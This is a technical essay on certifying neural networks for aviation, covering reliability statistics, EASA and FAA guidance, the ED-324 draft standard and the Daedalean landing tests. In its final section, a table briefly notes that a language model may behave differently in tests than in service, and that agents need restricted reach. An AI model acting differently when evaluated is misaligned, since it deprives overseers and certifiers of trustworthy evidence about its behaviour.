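A plant's own records can justify assuming a lower failure rate for a controller if they cover enough hours, and a short calculation gives the number needed. The calculation doesn't depend on what is inside the system, so it applies equally to a neural network, a conventional program and a human operator. This is attractive for neural networks because inspecting their weights reveals little.

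### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. Its chance of running for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 hours without a failure, a tester can claim a failure rate below about one in 1,000 hours. Supporting the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years for a single aircraft. If one failure occurs during the test, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of hours tested, and the tester needs over 50% more hours to support the same claim.

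The 95% confidence level means that a system with a rate above the target would have passed the test less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this system meets the target, which also depends on what people knew about the system before the test.

### Shortcuts that do not work

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the usual ways around this limit in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testing many copies at once doesn't shorten the wait for a failure enough. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, testers running ten copies would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait about 114 years.

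Testers can also fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the flight target and found that testers would have to fix 23 bugs. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The extrapolation also assumes that no fix introduces a new fault, which is hard to justify for a network because retraining can change every weight.

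How much redundancy helps depends on how often the redundant programs fail together. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, run once a second, and vote on the answer. If they fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they tend to fail together, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours, and measuring how often they fail together takes as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and made far more simultaneous errors than would be expected if they failed independently. Networks trained on the same images probably also fail on some of the same inputs.

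Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that engineers can test much faster than it operates in service. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to about 1.3 years. This doesn't help with a flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs a second, but it is more useful for a shutdown system that rarely has to act.

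Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test. An observer with no earlier evidence who sees t hours without a failure should expect only a 50:50 chance of another t hours without one. In one of their examples, a system is tested for 1,000 hours but must have an even chance of lasting a million. The observer can accept it only by starting with a 46% belief that it would last that long, which the test raises to just 50%.

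A company's good record with earlier products adds only modest confidence in its next one. If its last ten products all met their targets, and nothing else is known about its methods, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their earlier message but denied having set a fixed numerical limit for all software. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now about the simulator and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer is right.

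### What earlier evidence can save

Test results are rarely the only evidence. Engineers may also have proved some properties of a system or built a simple monitor around it. Conservative Bayesian inference combines such evidence with test results. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed an early form of it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The assessor need only state a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure the failure rate is below this goal", and the method finds the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

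Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked through a case with self-driving cars. Human drivers in the US had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe, the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Now suppose that the assessor is already 90% sure the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The calculation has four steps:

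1. The 90% belief gives odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour. A final confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19 ÷ 9 ≈ 2.11.
2. In the least favourable case, the good car only just meets its goal and the bad car is only just worse than a human driver. This makes them hardest to tell apart.
3. Over n miles, the good car avoids a fatality with probability e^(−1.09n ÷ 10¹⁰), and the bad car with probability e^(−1.09n ÷ 10⁸). The ratio of these has to reach 2.11.
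4. Solving for n gives about 69 million miles.

The earlier evidence reduces the required test mileage to a quarter. With only 10% initial confidence, the same calculation gives 476 million miles, more than the rule of three requires. The method can also require far more miles than the classical method when failures occur. For a slightly stricter target and a record with 43 fatalities, Zhao and colleagues calculate 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion.

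A saving of a quarter is useful for cars but not for aircraft. An assessor who was 90% sure that a system was 100 times better than the one-in-a-billion target would still need about 755 million failure-free hours. The assessor would also need evidence to justify that 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify conventionally, but then most of the confidence comes from the subsystem and little from the test.

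They also consider an updated vehicle, which is similar to a retrained network. Suppose the old version has covered 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the original test. An assessor would need good reasons for the 99%, because retraining can improve a network's average performance and still make it worse in some situations.

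### Bounds from learning theory

Training fits a network to a set of examples, so its error on them is usually lower than its error on new ones. Learning theory offers generalisation bounds, which limit the difference.

For a single network chosen in advance, the chance that its error on m random examples is lower than its true error by more than g is at most e^(−2mg²). But training chooses among many possible networks, and any of them might look good by luck. If there are N of them, the chance that at least one misleads by that much is at most N times as large. Setting this chance to δ and solving for g gives

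true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2m)

The true error is the share of wrong answers on all future inputs, and the training error is the share on the m training examples. N is the number of networks that training could have produced, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, for example 5%. The bound gets tighter with more examples and looser with a larger N.

If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, a network with W weights can take 2^(32W) forms, so ln N is about 22W. For one of the small ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, with 13,000 weights and an assumed million training examples, the last term is 0.38, so the true error could be 38 percentage points higher than the training error. For an image network with 10 million weights and a million training images, the term is 10.5, so the bound only shows that the error is below 1,050%. Reducing the term to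 one percentage point would take about a trillion images. Even if engineers could remove 90% of the weights, as AVSI says they often can, the term would still be 330% with a million images.

Real networks usually do much better, because the formula allows for the worst network that training could have picked. Tighter bounds exist, but it is simpler for developers to test the finished network on examples they held back. Because the network is fixed before the test, N is 1 and the network's size no longer matters. If it makes no errors on 100,000 independent test images, the rule of three limits its error rate to 3 in 100,000. For a camera that takes ten images a second, that limit still allows about one error every hour.

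Developers can also weaken this guarantee by reusing the test data. If they compare 100 finished versions and keep one that makes no errors, the 3 in the rule becomes ln(100 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 7.6. If they keep adjusting the network in response to its test results, this formula no longer applies.

EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich company developing autonomous flight software, examined such guarantees in two joint studies. The 2020 study used a network that guides landings. *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), the partners' announcement carried by Airscope, said their calculations showed that guaranteeing safety was feasible at the appropriate levels of criticality. EASA was more cautious on its own website, saying that the project had addressed the challenges under certain assumptions and for a specific use case.

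The follow-up study ended in 2021 and used a network that detects other aircraft. The current version of its report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), warns that uncontrolled testing of several models on the same test data can invalidate the guarantees. Developers also have to show that the guarantees still hold after they convert the network to run on aircraft hardware. Above all, the inputs in service must follow the same distribution as the data used in development, a condition the report calls "an essential prerequisite".

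### When service differs from the test

Every formula above assumes that the test examples are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in service. Suppose a network makes no errors on 100,000 test images, so the upper bound on its error rate is 3 in 100,000. In service, 1% of images show a low sun, which never appears in the test images, and the network misreads a tenth of the low-sun images. Its error rate in service is at least 1 in 1,000, over 30 times the bound. Another million test images from the same source would tighten the bound but move it further from the error rate in service.

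Engineers have few objective statistical tests of whether data is representative, according to *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, a paper by Nabney, Paven and colleagues from a project by Aston University and the classification society Lloyd's Register. They examined a medical network that tracks sleep from brain signals, and praised its developers for thorough testing, including a comparison with hand analysis on 7,200 samples. Even so, the network tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and nobody knew how a different type of recorder would affect it. The network's confidence estimates were also unreliable on new data.

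Little seems to have changed since then. In slides from a project on approving machine learning, EASA says that completeness and representativeness "often go unaddressed" and that tools for checking them are lacking. Agogino and colleagues list representative, relevant, complete and accurate data among the evidence an applicant needs, but do not say how much is enough for a given level of risk.

The examples also have to be independent. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so a thousand images taken at that rate may count as only a few separate tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where assessors doubt that their tests are independent.

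Service records can also support dangerously optimistic claims if they count failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that this can happen even when assessors try to use the records cautiously. It can be hard to tell whether a decision was a failure in the first place. When a monitor triggers braking and no accident follows, someone has to work out what would have happened without braking to judge whether it was necessary.

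*CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating reliability separately for each situation in autonomous driving. A developer can then see that a network is reliable in daylight and poor in fog, a difference that an overall average would hide. But the developer has to identify every situation and test each one separately. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free tests for one situation, and about 150,000 for 50 situations.

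### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software use code coverage to spot when their tests have missed something. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed an equivalent for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Unlike code coverage, it does not automatically reach 100% on the first input to a large network.

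Neuron coverage can still reach 100% too easily. In the two-probe network from the start, readings of 0.7 and 0.4 activate both hidden neurons, so that single test achieves full coverage with a threshold of zero. The network still gives the wrong answer when the probes read −0.4 and −0.5. A neuron can be active over a wide range of inputs and contribute to a wrong answer in only a small part of that range.

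Experiments on larger networks were discouraging. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added higher coverage as a goal to programs that generate misleading inputs. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased towards particular answers. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated another critical study and extended it to a larger model and sharper images. They confirmed that seeking coverage finds defects less effectively than following the network's gradients, which show how to change an input to cause an error.

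A high neuron coverage score is poor evidence that a network has few faults, although these results do not rule out a better measure. Developers can instead measure how much of the operating envelope their data covers, for example by distance, altitude and time of day. This relates more clearly to service conditions, but the number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added, and the measure misses any factor that developers did not list.

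### Landing approaches in Florida

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a complete system that the FAA and Daedalean tried out. A network finds the runway in a camera image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position relative to it and smooths the result over time. A separate check looks for images unlike the training data.

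In March 2021 the system flew on an experimental Cessna 182 in Florida, with FAA researchers present. The summary reports two flights and eighteen approaches, some designed to test robustness, but the appendix plots twenty approaches, eleven from the first flight and nine from the second. During the second flight, the camera's short exposure made the images darker than the scene looked to a person. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures.

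Eighteen approaches show that the system can work, but they support only a weak claim about reliability. Even if all eighteen had been flawless, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 15%. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 approaches without a failure. Each approach produced many images, but they were not independent, so they can't be counted as separate trials. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long errors persist, which matters because smoothing removes brief errors much better than lasting ones.

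The researchers also compared the positions in their training and validation data with the intended range, and calculated performance guarantees from the network's errors. A safety analysis then combined these results with the other parts of the system. They describe the analysis as limited in scope but say it contains all the elements of a full assessment. The FAA published the work as research and states that it is not agency policy.

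### Failure classes within reach

The table applies the rule of three to the FAA's failure classes. It assumes independent hours, realistic conditions and no failures.

| Failure condition | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 units running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
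| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Testing alone can support a claim about minor failures, and about major ones if the developer has a fleet or a trustworthy simulator. For hazardous failures, it can contribute to a wider argument, especially when an independent fallback reduces how reliable the network has to be. For catastrophic failures, no realistic amount of testing can show that a system is reliable enough, though it can reveal that it isn't.

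Systems that act only on demand are easier to test. Demonstrating the loosest failure rate allowed at SIL 4, one in 10,000 demands, takes about 30,000 independent simulated demands without a failure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

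The size of the permitted error matters as well as its frequency. EPA could rely on a 720-hour comparison at the Mahrt paper mill because it wanted accurate averages and could tolerate individual errors. A low failure rate on random inputs gives little protection against deliberate attacks, however long the test, because an attacker looks for the inputs that cause failures.

The committee that wrote DO-178B decided that statistical methods could not give enough confidence in airborne software, so the standard sets no numerical limit on software errors. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the authorities demanded a very low failure probability but accepted evidence of good practice, which could not show that the software met it.

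## Certifying the development process: from early guidelines to the European draft rules

Engineers have tried to extend this reliance on good practice from ordinary software to neural networks. They first had to define good practice for networks, because familiar checks such as tracing code to requirements do not work on weights. They chose to control the decisions people make about which data to collect and how to train and test the network. An authority could then judge the network partly by how carefully it was developed, without having to interpret the weights. EASA has built its draft rules for AI around this argument.

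### The Aston and Lloyd's Register guidelines

The researchers from Aston University and Lloyd's Register examined the sleep monitor to try out an early set of assessment guidelines. Nabney and colleagues presented the first results at a conference in 1997. They wanted assessors trained on ordinary software to be able to assess neural networks too.

Nabney and colleagues compared the program that trains a network to a compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine code, and the trained weights to that machine code. Because the training program is short and conventional, assessors can check it with existing methods. The data becomes part of the program, so developers have to control it as strictly as any other project document. They also have to record the random seeds, the starting numbers for the random choices made in training, so that someone else can repeat the work.

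Under the guidelines, an assessor checks that the developers followed a controlled, planned process, and that the finished network passes its tests and meets its specification. Nabney and colleagues thought neither check was enough on its own.

The developers of the sleep monitor had kept scripts that made every experiment repeatable, and had searched systematically for the best network size. But they set their performance targets only at the end of the project, when they could choose targets the network already met. They also had not asked doctors how serious each kind of misclassification would be.

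The second case study was a network for an engine management system, still at an early stage. Such systems look up ignition timing and fuel volume in tables that engineers fill in through long experiments, and the network was meant to replace the interpolation between entries. The developers had listed their objectives without ranking them, although the error that training minimises has to reflect how engine designers trade performance against emissions, economy and driveability. The assessors also had difficulty tracing design features to the specification, and nobody had tested an assumption about noise in the data.

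Aston University was developing the engine network, so it was helping assess its own work, but assessors from Lloyd's Register took part in both case studies.

Nabney and colleagues concluded that if developers work methodically and test properly, others should be able to check a neural network about as effectively as conventional software. Two case studies are thin support for this conclusion. The studies showed that assessors can find gaps in a project's records, but not that networks with better records fail less often. Nabney and colleagues also accepted that some checks relied on rules of thumb, which they thought undesirable in systems that need the highest integrity.

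### Kurd and Kelly ask for evidence about the product

In 2003 Kurd and Kelly objected that many published lifecycles for neural networks left out hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how a failure could hurt someone. The lifecycle they described for safety-critical systems begins with engineers listing the hazards and estimating how severe and how likely the resulting accidents are. The engineers then refine the design to meet the safety requirements that result from this analysis, analyse the finished system, and collect the evidence in a safety case.

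Kurd and Kelly's four criteria, such as never producing a hazardous output, all describe the finished network. They chose this form because they preferred arguments about the product to arguments that people had carried out a routine set of processes. To show that a network performs the right function, they wanted engineers to analyse its individual neurons and weights, not only how its outputs respond to its inputs.

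The process argument is meant to avoid this kind of inspection. Kurd and Kelly acknowledged that typical networks do not allow it, and suggested building networks from modules that engineers could analyse separately. Developers who wanted to use an ordinary network still could not meet the criteria in full.

### Learning assurance

EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, at 174 pages, and a second edition in March 2024, at 283 pages. The guidance sorts AI systems into three levels by their relation to the human user. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person who oversees them, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention.

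The guidance centers on learning assurance, a set of planned and documented steps for finding and correcting errors in data collection, training and testing. It extends the V-shaped process that software developers already follow, in which they work down from the system's requirements to the code and back up through tests at each stage. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, EASA adds a second V for the data and the model, making the whole process W-shaped.

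At first, EASA will accept only networks trained before installation with supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answer. Developers also cannot claim a lower DAL for a network merely because it is a small part of a larger system. Britain's military regulator similarly recommends that early uses rely on methods such as supervised learning and on models that stay fixed within a defined operating envelope (MAA, 2025).

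### A runway detector, step by step

A safety analysis might assign DAL C to a detector that finds the runway in a camera image and outlines it on the pilot's display. The level depends on the use as well as the network. Holzapfel and co-authors studied a network that reads runway signs, and its possible uses ranged from DAL D to DAL B.

The developers begin with requirements. They declare an operating envelope, such as paved runways seen in daylight from 500 metres to 3 kilometres away, and then work out how accurate the network has to be. Suppose the runway outline may be at most 10 metres off to the side at a distance of 1 kilometre, or about 0.57 degrees. If the camera spreads 60 degrees over 4,000 pixels, each pixel covers 0.015 degrees, and the limit is about 38 pixels. If the lens and camera mounting are allowed 18 of these, 20 are left for the network. As evidence for this step, the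 developers must provide the list of requirements and the reasoning that links each one to the needs of the whole system. A reviewer can therefore trace requirements as far as the network's output, but no further.

The data must also meet requirements. For example, developers have to limit labelling errors, because if people mark the corners of the runway by hand and are typically 5 pixels off, those errors alone use up a quarter of the network's error allowance.

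The next step is data management. Suppose the developers divide the envelope into five bands of distance, three times of day, four kinds of weather and three kinds of runway surface, which makes 180 combinations. A collection of 90,000 images averages 500 per combination, but it might include only 12 of wet concrete in the early evening from the farthest distance. The developers must then collect more images of that combination or remove it from the envelope. EASA expects records showing that the data is complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and that the training, validation and test sets suit the intended use.

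The developers should divide the images into training and test data by runway. If they divide them at random, images from the same landing will end up in both sets, and the network can score well on the test by memorizing the runway.

For training, developers record the network's design, the software versions, the settings and the data behind each version, so that an auditor can trace a fault to its cause. If they want the authority to rely on the training process, someone has to qualify the training tools. EASA prefers to rely on those tools as little as possible and to concentrate on the fixed network they produce. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI tools in general, which may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify their outputs.

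In model verification, the developers show that the trained network meets its requirements. They measure its errors on the test images, add noise and blur to see how quickly its accuracy falls, and estimate numerically how well it should do on new images. They also need some technical explanation of its behaviour. For instance, a heat map of the parts of an image that most influence the answer might show that the network is following a road beside the runway.

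Images of the same runway are not independent, so a large test set can make a network look more reliable than the evidence supports. If the 25,000 test images come from 50 runways and the network succeeds on every image, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runways where it fails is still about 6%.

The implementation step moves the network from a powerful training computer to a small one on the aircraft. To save memory, the developers may store each weight in 8 bits, as a multiple of 1/128. A weight of 0.8 then becomes 102/128, or about 0.797, and these rounding errors can add up from layer to layer. The developers have to document the conversion and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour. If the conversion moves the corners by up to 2 pixels on the test images, the trained version has to stay within 18 pixels to leave room for that shift.

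Finally, the developers check the deployed network as part of the complete system, with its real camera and computer. They also have to show that pilots get enough information to judge when to trust the outline. In service, the system records data for monitoring and for accident investigations. If the manufacturer later changes the computer, the earlier approval does not carry over automatically, and an analysis is needed to determine which steps to repeat.

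EASA's objectives state what an applicant must show, but good methods for showing it are still being developed. The agency sponsored a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), on generalisation, robustness and the completeness of data, and calls these topics central to making AI assurance feasible. Two developers could follow the same steps with very different thoroughness, so much depends on whether an assessor would stop the less thorough one.

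### Writing the rules with a future applicant

EASA developed much of this approach in two joint studies with Daedalean, the second of which, according to EASA, ended in May 2021. Daedalean says that EASA used the company's concept of learning assurance in its first guidance. In December 2021, the company applied for approval to install a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft, a product that EASA would judge by criteria the company had helped to write.

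Working this way made sense because EASA had never certified such a system, and a company with its own aircraft and images could find out which requirements were practical. Manufacturers and authorities also sit together on the committees that write most aviation standards. EASA published the results and sought other partners, including Collins Aerospace for the ForMuLA study. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show both research contracts with industry and the first applications contributing to the guidance.

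A company may steer the guidance towards evidence it can already produce and away from problems it has not solved. This can happen without bad faith, because engineers naturally recommend the methods they know. Public comment only partly corrects this, since few outsiders have the data to test whether a proposed method works.

Daedalean planned to upgrade its landing system to DAL B in 2024 so that the software could land an aircraft in an emergency, but EASA still accepts no machine learning at that level. This is some evidence that EASA is independent of the company, but it doesn't show that the individual objectives are strict enough. Reviewers who worked on neither the guidance nor the product could judge that better.

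### The European proposals

The guidance is not binding. For applications already under way, EASA turns it into "special conditions" and "certification review items", each of which applies to a single project. The general rules are to come in two stages.

EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications responding to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. It deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2, and covers both supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA left reinforcement learning, systems based on coded knowledge, hybrids and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

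EASA initially allowed three months for comments. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA set out their views during the consultation in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025). They want transparent and explainable systems, and insist that AI support pilots without replacing them and that humans keep full control. EASA agrees that the human role matters, but warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has training, useful alerts and a workable way to take over.

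The second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular fields. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the whole task, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks for amendment, from aircraft design and pilot licensing to drones and ground handling. EASA planned to publish this proposal in 2026 but had not yet done so as of September. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) gave the end of 2027 as the date for the rulemaking task.

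Meanwhile, the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Such operations would be hard to reconcile with the pilots' demand for full human control. The third issue is still draft guidance, so a developer cannot use it to claim that EASA accepts a reinforcement-learning controller.

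### The FAA starts from single projects

The FAA took the opposite approach and began with individual applications. In 2023 its advisers wrote that companies were reluctant to put machine learning into new products because certification was uncertain. According to FAA (2023), they wanted a roadmap detailed enough to show the order in which guidance would appear, including procedures for updating a network in an already certified system.

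The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles rather than detailed certification rules. Under it, existing methods apply unless they are clearly insufficient, and new uses begin where a failure would do little harm. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the designers. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the roadmap as a living document.

The FAA has since continued with meetings, research and individual projects. Its Florida tests with Daedalean had been partly a trial of the European approach, since one aim was to assess the W-shaped process for use in future FAA policy, according to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*. The question about updates remains open. At a panel described in Evans (2025), *Certifying the Future*, an engineer from Joby Aviation called safe updating "the next big question". *Safety Assurance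 for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report published that June, still notes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, although its research ended in 2024.

In its meetings with industry, the FAA has named six characteristics of a trained model that an applicant should turn into requirements. For the runway detector they could lead to questions like these:

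| Characteristic | Question about the detector |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its outlines match the labelled images? |
| Behaviour | What does it show inside its operating envelope, and what outside it? |
| Expected error | How far off will the outline be on a new approach? |
| Level of confidence | How sure are the developers of that figure? |
| Sensitivity | How far does the outline move if the image gets slightly darker? |
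| Data completeness | Do the images cover every permitted distance, surface and kind of light? |

An EASA applicant would answer most of these questions during model verification. The FAA differs in emphasis, in that it wants the case to rest on measurements of the deployed network, with less weight on how the network was developed.

### A joint standard, still in draft

With a common standard, manufacturers would have to make their case only once. SAE International and EUROCAE formed their joint committee in 2019 to write one, with members from industry, universities and the authorities. Airbus and Thales employees chair the European side. Its secretary is Radoslaw Zakrzewski, apparently the engineer behind the fuel gauge proofs.

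The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a first edition limited to fixed networks trained by supervised learning, at DAL C or below. That edition covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management, but not information security or human factors. It treats a model and the processing of its inputs and outputs as one unit, the "machine learning constituent". Existing standards still apply to the system above that unit and to the software and hardware below it.

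The committee has been slow from the start. It planned to publish its statement of concerns within six months but did not do so until April 2021. A first ballot on the standard ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The standard is still a draft, according to the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*. EASA worries that the standard will come too late to support the European rules.

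Other dates have slipped too:

| Milestone | Earlier target | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| First edition of ED-324/ARP6983 | June 2026 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| Use cases showing how to apply the standard | Spring 2026 | Draft, due 30 June 2027 |
| EASA guidance on Level 3 systems | End of 2025 | Proposed version published June 2026 |
| Certification of Daedalean's traffic detector | 2023, then early 2025, then end of 2025 | None reported by January 2026 |

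The delay harms safety as well as business, because a standard gives assessors criteria for challenging a weak application. But the 1,800 comments suggest that the engineers who would have to use the draft did not yet agree on it.

### No certified network yet

There is no public record of a civil authority certifying an airborne function that depends on a trained neural network, at any DAL, though two projects have come close.

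Collins Aerospace reached agreement with the FAA on how to show compliance for its cruise altitude network, a DAL D function, after supplying test results and descriptions of the network, its operating envelope, and its training data and process. The work took more than a year, and the agreement can be used for several kinds of equipment approval. Kyle Ford of Collins told the panel described by Evans that the function was nothing new and that the goal was "to test the certification path itself". The project met that goal, but no certificate for the product has been published yet.

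DAL D also made the test easier, because at that level DO-178C does not require measuring code coverage, one of the checks that break down for neural networks. Some engineers believe that the existing standard can be applied slightly beyond DAL D. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) goes through the standard's objectives for a proposed way of developing a network, and the speakers in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II* presented a workflow that they say can meet all the objectives at DAL D and C. They also noted that no authority yet recognised a means of compliance for such systems, even at low criticality.

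Daedalean aimed higher, at DAL C. In April 2022 the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA issued a certification review item for its traffic detector, and the parties began discussing what the company would have to show. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that certification was expected by early 2025. That August, Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, quoted the chief executive as aiming for the end of the year. He described a familiar set of evidence: one dataset for training, a separate one for verification, and a network that the company locks before installation.

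In January 2026, Aerospace Testing International reported that Destinus, a developer of civil and military flight technology, had completed its purchase of Daedalean for about $225 million. The report does not mention a certificate. Daedalean is to continue its civil work, but its former chief executive now runs Destinus's military programmes, and military customers may not need civil certification.

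Other applicants may have made more progress without announcing it. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several manufacturers and suppliers had applied to EASA, and that the first formal approvals were due by the end of that year. Authorities do not announce every step, so a recent approval could have gone unnoticed, particularly for a minor advisory function.

### Can a good process vouch for the product?

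A developer can follow every step, keep all the records in order and still produce a dangerous network. The runway detector might succeed on all 50 test runways and yet outline a taxiway whenever its paint is fresher than the runway's. Cofer (2023) asks how anyone can show that training has not introduced such unintended behaviour. The FAA worries that the draft standard concentrates on development and gives too little weight to the finished network.

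The same gap exists for ordinary software, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, but aircraft have at least flown for decades with software built to DO-178B and its successor. If those programs had often failed dangerously, airlines and authorities would have noticed. Networks built under learning assurance have no comparable record and can acquire one only after authorities start to approve them.

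The committee first replies that it has limited the standard's use. Engineers still have to analyse the hazards of the whole system, and they cannot use the standard if that analysis assigns a level above DAL C or if the network learns in service. Performance requirements come from the system level, and a deployed model must meet them to qualify, however well its developers followed the process. The committee then equates safety in machine learning with meeting agreed performance thresholds.

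This last conclusion is too strong. Two detectors can have the same error rate on the test images even if one makes errors scattered across many approaches and the other makes all of its errors at a single airport. Software that smooths the outline over time could correct many of the first detector's errors, but with the second detector, pilots landing at that airport would get a wrong outline every time. A performance threshold protects them only if one is set for each airport.

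A better defence of the process is that the product tests depend on it. A perfect score means little if the test images were also in the training data, and an assessor cannot reliably detect that from the finished weights. The same is true if labels were wrong, or if the developer tried a hundred networks and reported the best. Records of who handled the data, and when, make the FAA's "expected error" believable. Nabney and colleagues were right to ask for evidence about both the process and the product, as EASA and the FAA do in practice.

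The DAL determines how much of the assurance must come from the development process alone. At DAL D and C, testing can support the target directly, and good records mainly show that the test was fair. At DAL B and A, testing falls far short of the target, and the process would have to provide the remaining evidence. The committee has not agreed on any guidance for those levels.

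## Which of these arguments hold for general-purpose AI

EASA has left generative AI out of its first proposed rules, and the joint aviation standard covers only fixed networks trained for a stated task. A company that wanted to certify a general-purpose system would therefore have to rely on the older arguments. Each of those worked because of some feature of the network's task, such as having only five numerical inputs or having an analyser to compare the network's output with.

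A large language model is a network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, which it uses repeatedly until a task is done. The table compares what the older arguments depended on with what these systems provide.

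| Argument | What made it work | Language models and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proof over the input range | A few numerical inputs and a property that engineers could write down | Fails for the model, but can work for some of its outputs |
| Stability of learning | An equation for how the error changes | Fails |
| Run-time monitor | A measurable danger, time to act and a safe fallback | Works for some actions, rarely for text |
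| Equivalence to an instrument | A trusted reference | Works only where someone can check the answer |
| Independent safety layers | Layers that the network cannot affect, and a limit on how often it needs them | Works if the operator restricts what the agent can reach and how fast it acts |
| Test statistics | Tests that resemble service | Weaker, because the model may behave differently in tests |
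| Controlled development | A stated task to collect data for | Works for a narrow product, not for the original training |

### Fixed weights, changing behaviour

In most products, a language model's weights stay fixed in service, so the model is "static" as Agogino and colleagues define the term. Their certification advice covers only static feedforward networks that developers train offline on labelled examples. But their definition concerns only the network's weights and structure. A language model's output also depends on its context, which is all the text it receives, including the developer's instructions, the user's question, any retrieved documents and its own earlier output.

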